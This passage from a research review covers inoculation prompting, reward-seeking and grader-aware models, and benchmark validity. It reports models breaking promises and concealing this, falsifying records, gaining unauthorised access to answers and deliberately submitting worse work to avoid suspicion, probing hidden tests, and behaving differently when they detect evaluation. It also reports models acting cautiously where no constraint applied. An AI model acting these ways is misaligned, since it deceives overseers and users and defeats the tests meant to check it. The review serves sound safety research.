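| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat | Python template to fill in | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chat examples | Python template to fill in | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Note about preparing a class | near 0% | 7.1% |

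The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the Python template, so the template alone isn't responsible. In the first row, mixing in helpful examples almost eliminated misaligned answers to plain questions but not to questions that looked like code, so an ordinary test could miss the problem. In the second row, training on helpful conversations afterwards removed nearly all of the effect, even with the cue, though this may not hold for larger systems. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment in chat tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

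Inoculated models showed the same dependence on context. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated a 7-billion-parameter model against harmful advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without an instruction and 48.1% with that prompt.

Harmless instructions can have the same effect as telling a model to be evil, so instruction-following alone doesn't explain the misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues got such answers from inoculated models with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model. Tan and colleagues had already found that "You write secure code" could also produce them.

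The clearest case is a persona that Dubiński and colleagues trained into GPT-4.1, using about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 that asked for answers in a distinctive format and matched Adolf Hitler's biography. When a test question used that format, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Ten other models were inoculated by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave that name at most 1% of the time when tested without the instruction, but close to 100% of the time with it. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates. This is effectively a conflict test, because the prompt resembles the training instruction in wording but forbids the behaviour, and the models often followed the wording.

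The size of the effect is hard to predict. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", models that differed only in random seed gave the name between 0% and 90% of the time. With another inoculation instruction, the persona returned only when the test prompt was very close to the original. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token to try to create a sharper boundary, but negating the prompt or replacing the token with English synonyms often still produced the behaviour, and results again varied widely between seeds.

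Similar wording is only part of the explanation. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal state just before it replied to various test prompts with its average state on the inoculated training examples. The similarity of these states was a better predictor of how strongly a prompt brought back misaligned answers (rank correlation 0.89) than the similarity of the texts (0.67). Kwon and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't show that the similar state causes the behaviour.

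Some forms of training weaken the link between a feature of the prompt and the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation instruction that asked for them. Restoring the instruction produced misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training responses, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. When GPT-4.1 had written them, an instruction with the opposite meaning had no effect. With the instruction restored, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time after training on responses that included written reasoning, and 18.4% after training on responses generated without reasoning.

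Large-scale reinforcement learning usually has both features, which may be why inoculation worked well for MacDiarmid and colleagues. They measured its benefit with the instruction absent. Dubiński and colleagues also found that inoculation helps in that condition, but they didn't test reinforcement learning. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made only two of the six models they tested more responsive to requests for the unwanted behaviour.

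*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a possible repair, in which developers train an inoculated model further so that it gives its normal answers even when the instruction returns. Developers can do this because they know which instruction they added, but they don't know which cues came in by accident with a batch of training data, such as whatever makes Haiku 4.5 deny that 5 plus 8 is 13. To find such cues, Dubiński and colleagues suggest testing in as many contexts as possible or using automated searches like the one Murray and colleagues built, though they doubt that even broad testing would reliably find every trigger.

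## When the cue is the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, such as a test script, a reward model or a human rater, scores every output. A language model whose training data describes how companies train such models can try to predict what its grader will reward, and produce that. The grader's preferences then serve as a cue. Unlike with most cues, more varied training may not reveal that the model relies on it.

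Training cases in which a cue fails can expose most cues, as moving the coin in a few levels did in CoinRun. No such case exists when the cue is the grader. Let $G(x)$ be the answer that the grader scores highest on task $x$, and $T(x)$ the intended answer. A model that gives $G(x)$ earns the same reward as one that gives $T(x)$ when the two answers agree, and more when they differ, perhaps because the tests miss a bug. The same is true of any task added to training. Searching for high-regret levels helped the maze agents, but it doesn't help here because a model that always gives $G(x)$ has no regret.

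When a model guesses wrongly about the grader and loses reward, training may correct the guess but leave in place the strategy of predicting the grader. Wide training therefore need not remove this strategy, but it doesn't follow that models will learn it. Predicting a grader takes knowledge and extra reasoning, so doing the task may be easier. A comment on *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 essay critical of some of this research, suggests that when prompts are realistic and graders apply complex criteria, the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants.

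### Changing what a model believes

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a way to measure *reward-seeking*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines the term as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its behaviour depend on what it believes the grader rewards. Earning a lot of reward doesn't by itself make a model reward-seeking. The CoinRun agent earned plenty, but nothing suggests that it represented a grader. Cheating isn't sufficient either, because a model can learn a fixed habit of skipping difficult tests without considering who checks them. The definition covers models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that want it for another purpose, such as avoiding further training.

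An obvious way to test whether a model follows the grader is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a model that answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number, because the prompt also contained unrelated text about a grader that rewarded even numbers. But capable models often recognise such prompts as tests. In one transcript that the researchers selected, GPT-5.5 noticed that the grader and the user wanted different things, treated this as a test, and wrote the code the user wanted. A model that simply cared about the user would have written the same code, so the code alone doesn't show why GPT-5.5 did what the user wanted.

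The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training, a method called *synthetic document fine-tuning*. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a feature with two options, neither of them better. One example is whether Python code builds a list with a one-line "comprehension" or with a loop.
2. Choose two parties, the grader and an opponent such as OpenAI's leadership.
3. Have a language model write about 4,600 documents on each party's preference, such as memos, news articles and textbooks. They describe what the party prefers and never how AI models behave, so the trained model can't simply imitate them.
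4. Fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and the leadership prefers loops. Fine-tune a second copy on the reverse.
5. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions.

If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is the rate of feature $f$ in the copy that learned that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the opponent $D$ prefers the alternative, the measure is

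$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A model that always follows the grader scores 100 percentage points, one that ignores the documents scores 0, and one that always follows the opponent scores −100. When the researchers average over several features, they use log-odds, $\ln\big(R/(1-R)\big)$, instead of $R$, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further toward that limit.

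The documents include an opponent because a model's beliefs about one party affect its beliefs about another. In early experiments, the documents covered only one party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns only that the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too.

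The procedure is a conflict test, with the conflict in the model's beliefs instead of the input. It also partly gets around Santos-Grueiro's theorem, because a model that follows the grader should now behave differently from one that follows the developer.

### Checking the measure on known cases

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the method detects what a model is following. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and user was 81 points.

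On three other sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please the user leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. That is plausible, but a method biased towards the grader would give the same result, and the documents about the grader might have been more convincing. This version did move towards the user compared with the original model, so changes in the measure seem more trustworthy than its absolute level.

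A second check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. The models earned reward by passing unit tests, and they learned to edit the tests. The table shows the gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions, averaged over three opponents: the user, the leadership and EU law.

| Model | Before training on hackable tasks | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
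| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain why the models became more responsive to a grader's preferences about loops. Redwood had also observed, without using this measure, that gpt-oss-120b internalized the cheating more deeply than Kimi K2.5 did.

### More training, more attention to the grader

The main experiment used four checkpoints, versions saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run during the development of OpenAI's o3. The run trained capabilities and came before any safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

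On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest against all three opponents, and the researchers put the probability of an increase at 1.000 for each. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, although the user probably gained some influence relative to EU law (0.980). Because these gaps measure only relative influence, all three parties could have lost influence together. That seems less likely for EU law, which the researchers included because they expected it to have little influence on code to begin with.

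The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but on a set that combined code with ethical dilemmas, the probability that the grader's influence had increased relative to the user's was only 0.171. On the most realistic programming exercises, the three probabilities were between 0.598 and 0.806. These probabilities account for the limited number of answers sampled but not for variation between fine-tuning runs, because each setting used a single fine-tuned copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%, but the five runs shared most of their documents.

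A preference for loops is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In a task called Broken Promises Coding, the model needs a restricted editing tool to finish a program. To get access rights, it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One set of documents implied that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other implied the reverse. The table shows how often the model made the promise and broke it.

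| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. A second task, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies safety records, showed the same pattern.

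Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its level before fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, regardless of who the documents said wanted it. The late checkpoint's rate stayed close to its earlier level when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, but collapsed when they said it rewarded honesty.

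Later checkpoints may also just be better at using what they read. Among the longest fifth of responses on ten of the task sets, the share that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% to 11%. When the researchers kept only responses that recalled the claims correctly, the grader's average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on each set, so the comparison rests on very few and perhaps unusual cases. When asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly, so a simple failure to learn it is unlikely.

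The results come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and OpenAI did not release the o3 checkpoints. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b, which is public, also leans towards the grader by 33 points, so the behaviour isn't confined to unfinished models, though the absolute level of that lean is the less trustworthy part of the measure.

### What models write about their graders

Some of this also appears in models' written reasoning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the same o3 run. They use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about scoring or monitoring that isn't part of the situation the prompt describes. For example, one response to an impossible coding task discussed hidden tests that might run after submission.

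*Evaluation awareness*, recognising that a situation is a test, is a narrower behaviour than metagaming. Over the run, the share of responses on alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability, although metagaming increased there too. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because metagaming also rose on the record-falsification task, where reasoning length hardly changed.

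Incentives seem to affect how often a model mentions that it is being evaluated. In one task, the prompt told the model that it was being evaluated and that a high score would block its deployment. Over training, the model referred to the evaluation much more often. This increase did not occur when the prompt said that a low score would block deployment. If the model had only learned to recognise tests, the two versions should have given similar results.

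Safety training had mixed effects. The table compares the late checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI deployed.

| Task | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, deployed o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Test where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Record falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |

On record falsification, misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to be honest for the intended reason or to stop writing about the grader, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which. In the test where a high score blocks deployment, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* notes that o3 scored lower than the late checkpoint there, and quotes Schoen and Nitishinskaya saying that further capabilities training after safety training increased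 reasoning about reward again. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo's work with OpenAI, the speaker says that some alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness.

Such reasoning is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of ChatGPT turns in another sample. These rates include only reasoning that a model wrote down, and most everyday requests don't look much like a graded task.

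Højmark and colleagues cite reports of related behaviour in other models. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report that accompanies the model, describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. They also cite a June 2026 evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

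The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This makes testing before release less reliable.

A model can notice that someone is scoring it and ignore the fact, or it can follow a grader without saying so. In tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports an experiment closer to a causal test. According to passages quoted under *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a forum post about the July study, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of the grader while it worked. The model's measured reward fell, but its behaviour changed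 mostly in superficial ways, such as showing fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. Anthropic saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour.

### The grader as an instruction

One reply to this research is that the model may be doing what it thinks it has been asked to do. A model can't see its developers' intentions, so it has to infer from text what the person who wrote it wants. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* makes this objection to the idea of metagaming, arguing that if a prompt looks like a test, reasoning about who wrote it and why is part of understanding it.

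The grader is also good evidence of what a developer wants. A programmer who receives a vague request and a precise test suite will usually treat the tests as the specification. In the July study, the grader was OpenAI's own, so a model that learns that OpenAI's leaders praise loops but the grader rewards comprehensions could reasonably conclude that the company wants comprehensions.

Some evidence fits this reading. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign of the malicious persona associated with emergent misalignment, even in responses where the model misbehaved. According to a comment in the forum discussion of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, the model often reasons its way to the conclusion that the developers wanted the misaligned action. The comment compares this to inoculation prompting, except that the permission comes from the model's own reasoning instead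 of the prompt.

The idea that the model believed it had permission explains broken promises less well. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It considered whether the task might be testing for that and decided that the grader probably just ran unit tests. It then called its own plan "explicit deception" and broke the promise without telling the user. A model that believed it had permission would have had little reason to hide what it did, or to make its work worse to avoid suspicion, as the Claude model did. These are single cases and can't show how often models reason this way.

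*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* also separates "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A reflex is a habit that was rewarded in training and continues when it no longer is. The essay's author finds that Claude Opus readily agrees that a user dislikes one of its habits, then carries on with it. A model that was trying to please anyone, even a careless judge, should stop. In the July study, models changed their behaviour to suit a preference they had only just learned, which is evidence of something more flexible. The essay's author accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but disagrees about how much of a deployed model's everyday misbehaviour this explains. One model could easily have both reflexes and a more general tendency to follow the grader.

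Two further belief experiments would help show whether a model is pursuing reward or obeying what it presumes is an instruction. In the July study, the parties' preferences conflicted, but a model could still take the grader's preferences as the company's real requirement. One experiment could use new documents that rule out this interpretation, and the other could use documents that keep the requirement but remove the reward.

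| What the documents would imply | Model pursuing reward | Model treating the grader as an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Developers know the grader's preference is a mistake and want models to ignore it, but it still sets the score | Follows the grader | Ignores the grader |
| The grader's preference states what developers want, but nobody will score this task | Has no reason to follow it | Follows it |

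A model with reflexes would behave the same in both cases, whatever the documents implied.

Other motives could complicate the results. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model might want to be deployed, regardless of reward. Such a model would follow a grader whose scores decided which version the company released, and might ignore one whose scores did not affect the release. Researchers could test for this by varying what the scores are used for.

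These experiments work only if the model absorbs the documents and remembers them during the task. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get reliable effects, and they warn that finding no effect in a new model could mean that it doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. In the discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, someone replying for the study's team predicts that fake documents may stop working on future models that are better at noticing false information.

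## What passing or failing a changed test shows about understanding

People who test language models often conclude either that a model understands a subject because it passed a test, or that it never understood the subject because it failed once someone changed the test. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes entrenched camps of optimists and pessimists. The most extreme optimists think success on tasks that seem to require thought is enough to show that a model has the ability, while the most extreme pessimists think no amount of success is enough, because of how the model achieves it.

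Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, how that ability shows on a particular occasion under particular constraints. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965. It also cites Firestone (2020), who argued that comparisons between people and machines should respect it. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. A language model trained only to continue text may fail to answer in the required format while still assigning a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

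A simple formula shows how much a single score leaves open. Suppose a model applies the intended rule to a share $k$ of the questions and slips on a share $s$ of those. It answers the rest in some other way, such as by a cue, and gets a share $g$ of them right. Its score is

$$k(1-s)+(1-k)\,g.$$

A model can score 80% by applying the rule every time but slipping on a fifth of the questions, or by never applying the rule and relying on a cue that works 80% of the time. Changing the test can alter the slip rate $s$ or the cue's success rate $g$, so a lower score on the new version needn't mean that $k$, the rate at which the model applies the rule, was low on the old one.

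Ignoring $g$ gives a model too much credit. Van Duijn and colleagues call this anthropomorphism when it comes from reading human-like tendencies into the model's output. Ignoring $s$ gives the model too little credit. Millière and Rathkopf (2026) use the term *anthropocentric bias* for dismissing an ability because a model doesn't achieve it in a recognisably human way, or for holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet. Comparisons can also be uneven in simpler ways, for example when human participants get instructions and practice trials but the model gets neither.

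### Passing without the nouns

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested how well models do when a language test no longer contains the information that people need. They removed every noun from MultiNLI (MNLI), the collection of sentence pairs described earlier, which made many pairs difficult or impossible for people to label. They did the same with ANLI, a similar test that has fewer cues because people were asked to write sentences for it that would fool strong models.

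To compare systems with different scores on the intact test, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one kept:

$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{changed}}-c}{s_{\text{intact}}-c},$$

where $c$ is chance. With three possible labels, a fall from 90% to 60% gives an $R$ of 47%. The table shows $R$ for eight language models and for RoBERTa, an older kind of model trained specifically on such tasks. The ANLI figures average three rounds of the test.

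| System | Kept on MNLI | Kept on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43% | 38% |

Every system that answers directly kept more on MNLI than on ANLI. Model size made little difference, as the two versions of OLMo show.

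Removing words also distorted how the models answered. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI pairs, compared with 52% on the intact test. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score across all the pairs, then choosing the label with the highest result. DeepSeek kept 22% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI before the correction and 49% after it. The preference for one label therefore hid more than half of what the model could still do, which is a fault of performance in the sense above.

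Grok 4.7 is the exception, and its small gap might mean that reasoning makes a model less dependent on cues. But the researchers couldn't apply the correction to Grok or to Mistral Large 3, which has the next smallest gap, because neither provides scores for its possible answers. They also tested Grok on only 400 pairs per task. The evidence that reasoning models behave differently is therefore weak.

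Models could do well on the damaged MNLI pairs because cues survive the damage, or because they saw the test during training and recognise what is left of it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public collection of training data used for the previous version of OLMo. They found the first sentence of the pair for 72% and 71% of items in the first two rounds of ANLI, but for only 21% of MNLI items. If familiar text helped models cope with the damage, their performance should have fallen less on ANLI than on MNLI. Within each test, performance fell about as much on pairs whose text was in the collection as on the others.

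The results fit the cue explanation better, at least for some models. A simple classifier that sees only the second sentence gets 54.3% of MNLI labels and 42% to 43% of ANLI labels right. For Qwen and both versions of OLMo, removing nouns hurt performance less on the MNLI pairs this classifier could solve than on the rest. Keeping only nouns and verbs, which removes cue words like "not" and "never", hurt performance more on those pairs. The other models showed this pattern only in part or not at all.

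The researchers then wrote a test that no model could have seen. They took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write a second sentence for each pair. For some pairs, the models followed MNLI's original instructions and examples, and for others they followed instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. After volunteers checked the labels, the test had 168 pairs in MNLI's style and 148 without the cues, plus 52 taken from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

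With nouns removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free pairs (37% to 57%). With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free pairs (62% to 74%) than on the MNLI-style pairs (42% to 59%). Memorisation can't explain either result. The cue-free sentences are also longer, and a single volunteer labelled most of the pairs. But it isn't obvious that sentence length alone would reverse the advantage when a different class of words is removed.

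Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that robustness on familiar tests of this kind "tells us more about the benchmark than about the model". A model with no nouns to work from has to guess, and "never" is a reasonable basis for a guess. The same model may use the whole sentence when it gets one, so these guesses don't show that it answers ordinary MNLI questions by cue. On the intact cue-free pairs, every language model was right at least 93% of the time, so all of them could draw the inference without the usual cues.

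A model can also do well on a damaged test without relying on cues. The researchers also tested six models on 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, in which a model answers a biomedical question using passages of evidence. With the evidence removed, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. A classifier trained only on the wording of the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer, so the models most likely knew the biology already. Answering from prior knowledge is the right way to pass a test of medical knowledge, but it lets a model pass a reading test without doing the task.

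### What a benchmark measures

*Construct validity* is how well a test score supports a claim about what the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can measure a trait such as extraversion directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, 32.4% included a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

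Those percentages depend on judgement, since two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The gaps still matter, because a claim that a model "reasons" needs a definition of reasoning and some evidence that the test requires it. Bean and colleagues give the example of competition mathematics problems written for people without calculators. These problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers.

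Systems with equal scores can also behave differently in ways that matter. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should study how AI agents behave as well as whether they succeed. They describe controllers that could only switch fully on or fully off. These controllers earned as much reward as conventional ones on standard simulated tasks, but such jerky control can damage a real machine.

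### Tests borrowed from people

Many language-model benchmarks reuse exams written for people. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a short exam can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong and write haikus with the same fault, so one question is enough to reveal the mistake.

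In their formal version, $f(x)$ is 1 if someone accepts $x$ as a correct use or definition of a concept and 0 otherwise, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that

$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all }x\in S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*.$$

A person who passes the keystone must therefore have the right concept. The same holds for a language model if its possible interpretations also lie within $\mathcal{F}_h$. But a model that can misunderstand haikus in a way no person would may pass the keystone and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that were only facades. The argument has the same structure as Santos-Grueiro's theorem. Here, the prior knowledge that rules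 out the odd hypotheses comes from our experience of other people.

Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but failed to complete a poem in that scheme.

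When asked to produce an example of a concept they had defined, models failed 40% of the time, the same rate as when asked to edit one. The reported *potemkin rate* for classifying examples is 0.55, but the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. The models were therefore wrong in about 27.5% of cases. In a second, automated measure, models graded their own answers to questions related to ones they had got right. This measure is also doubled, so its average of 0.62 means that the grade was wrong about 31% of the time.

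Mancoridis and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that defining a concept may be too easy a test of understanding, since a student can memorise the quadratic formula without knowing how to use it. They therefore also required several correct classifications before counting a concept as understood, and found that this made models only modestly more reliable on further questions. The second is that people might fail the same tasks. Their reply to this is weaker, because it relies on examples of errors that people who understood the concept supposedly wouldn't make.

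The study would have been more convincing with a human comparison group. In the psychology part, models had to recognise biases such as the sunk cost fallacy in posts from an internet forum, and behavioural scientists supplied the correct answers. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably disagree with an expert about some of those posts. Without knowing how often, we can't rule out that people show the same pattern of errors as the models.

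The self-grading results also suggest that some errors are slips. The researchers asked models to write an example of a concept, then asked them separately whether the example fit the concept. On a scale where 1 is no better than chance, inconsistency was 0.64 for GPT-4o but only 0.03 for o3-mini and 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason before answering. The study is good evidence that a correct definition from these 2024 and early 2025 models was a poor guide to whether they could apply the concept, but weaker evidence that they held a non-human version of it.

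### When a changed test produces a failure

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known example of the opposite inference. The researchers turned some of GSM8K's school-level word problems into templates so that they could change the names and numbers. Scores fell when only the numbers changed, and fell by up to 65% when the researchers added a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were trying to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

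The falls fit that explanation, but other explanations predict them too. A model that knows the right method and gets each step right 98% of the time will solve 92% of four-step problems but only 85% of eight-step problems, because longer problems give it more chances to slip. New numbers can likewise lower scores by making the arithmetic harder, as in the example of exams without calculators. And a reader used to school mathematics may assume that every fact in a problem is there for a reason, so one who uses an irrelevant fact could simply have misread the question.

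The size of the fall in score helps to separate these possibilities. If a model could only recite solutions it had seen, changing the numbers should reduce its score to almost nothing. A fall of a few points suggests that it can usually apply the method, perhaps with some help from familiar wording. A fall after adding an irrelevant clause is harder to explain by arithmetic slips, because the correct calculation hasn't changed. Testing people on the altered problems would show how much of that fall comes from ordinary expectations about word problems.

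Van Duijn and colleagues describe cases where a further test narrowed down the cause of a failure. Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". For example, they may name a celebrity's parent but not the celebrity when given the parent. Models reverse the facts without difficulty when the facts are in the prompt, so the problem lies in how training stores facts, rather than in a failure to grasp that the relation works both ways.

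The same ability can also look present or absent depending on the test. GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely English sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding method was the same. Some of the correct answers in the first group were probably good guesses. In the second group, the model may have decoded some messages correctly and then changed them into something more familiar. Newer reasoning models do much better on such tasks, but their accuracy still depends on how likely the answer text is.

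### One edit that should reverse the answer

A better test changes only the fact that should determine the answer, then checks whether the answer changes. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, based on a question that spread online in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? Most models recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash.

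A model that says "drive" may have noticed this, or it may simply prefer driving as the safer recommendation. Changing the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash can distinguish the two, because the person can then leave the car at home. Li and colleagues used this principle to write CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of everyday scenarios. In each pair, one version contains an unstated constraint, and a small edit, such as replacing "couch" with "lamp", removes it. They kept only pairs where at least four of five human raters agreed on the best action in each version and the edit reversed that action.

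If $p_A$ is how often a model chooses the cautious action when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ is how often it does so when the constraint is absent, its *selectivity* is

$$S=p_A-p_R.$$

A model that always responds correctly scores 1. One that ignores the constraint scores 0, whichever action it prefers.

| | Cautious when needed | Cautious when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
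| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so it would have ranked first among the ten models on an ordinary test. It came fourth on selectivity because it often acted as if a constraint applied when it didn't. All ten models acted on a constraint that didn't apply more often than they missed one that did. The human figures are somewhat inflated, since the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios.

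A conflict test alone has the same weakness as the original car-wash question. A model that always answered "doesn't follow" would be right on every HANS example where shared words wrongly suggest that one sentence follows from the other.

Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models whose probabilities they could read. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is fine if the shop is near. They measured each model's preference as the log-odds of walking over driving. A model that treated the need for a car as decisive would say "drive" to the car wash at every distance, and its log-odds wouldn't vary much. No model behaved like this. Every model's preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the car wash only lowered the whole curve, by 2.0 to 10.1 log-odds on average.

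GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models that reliably answered "drive". Its curve moved by just 2.5, but this was enough to make it answer "drive" because it had little preference for walking to begin with, scoring only 0.9 even for a coffee shop 10 metres away. At least one model that failed had shifted four times as far, so it was more sensitive to the constraint than the model that passed, although their answers suggest the opposite.

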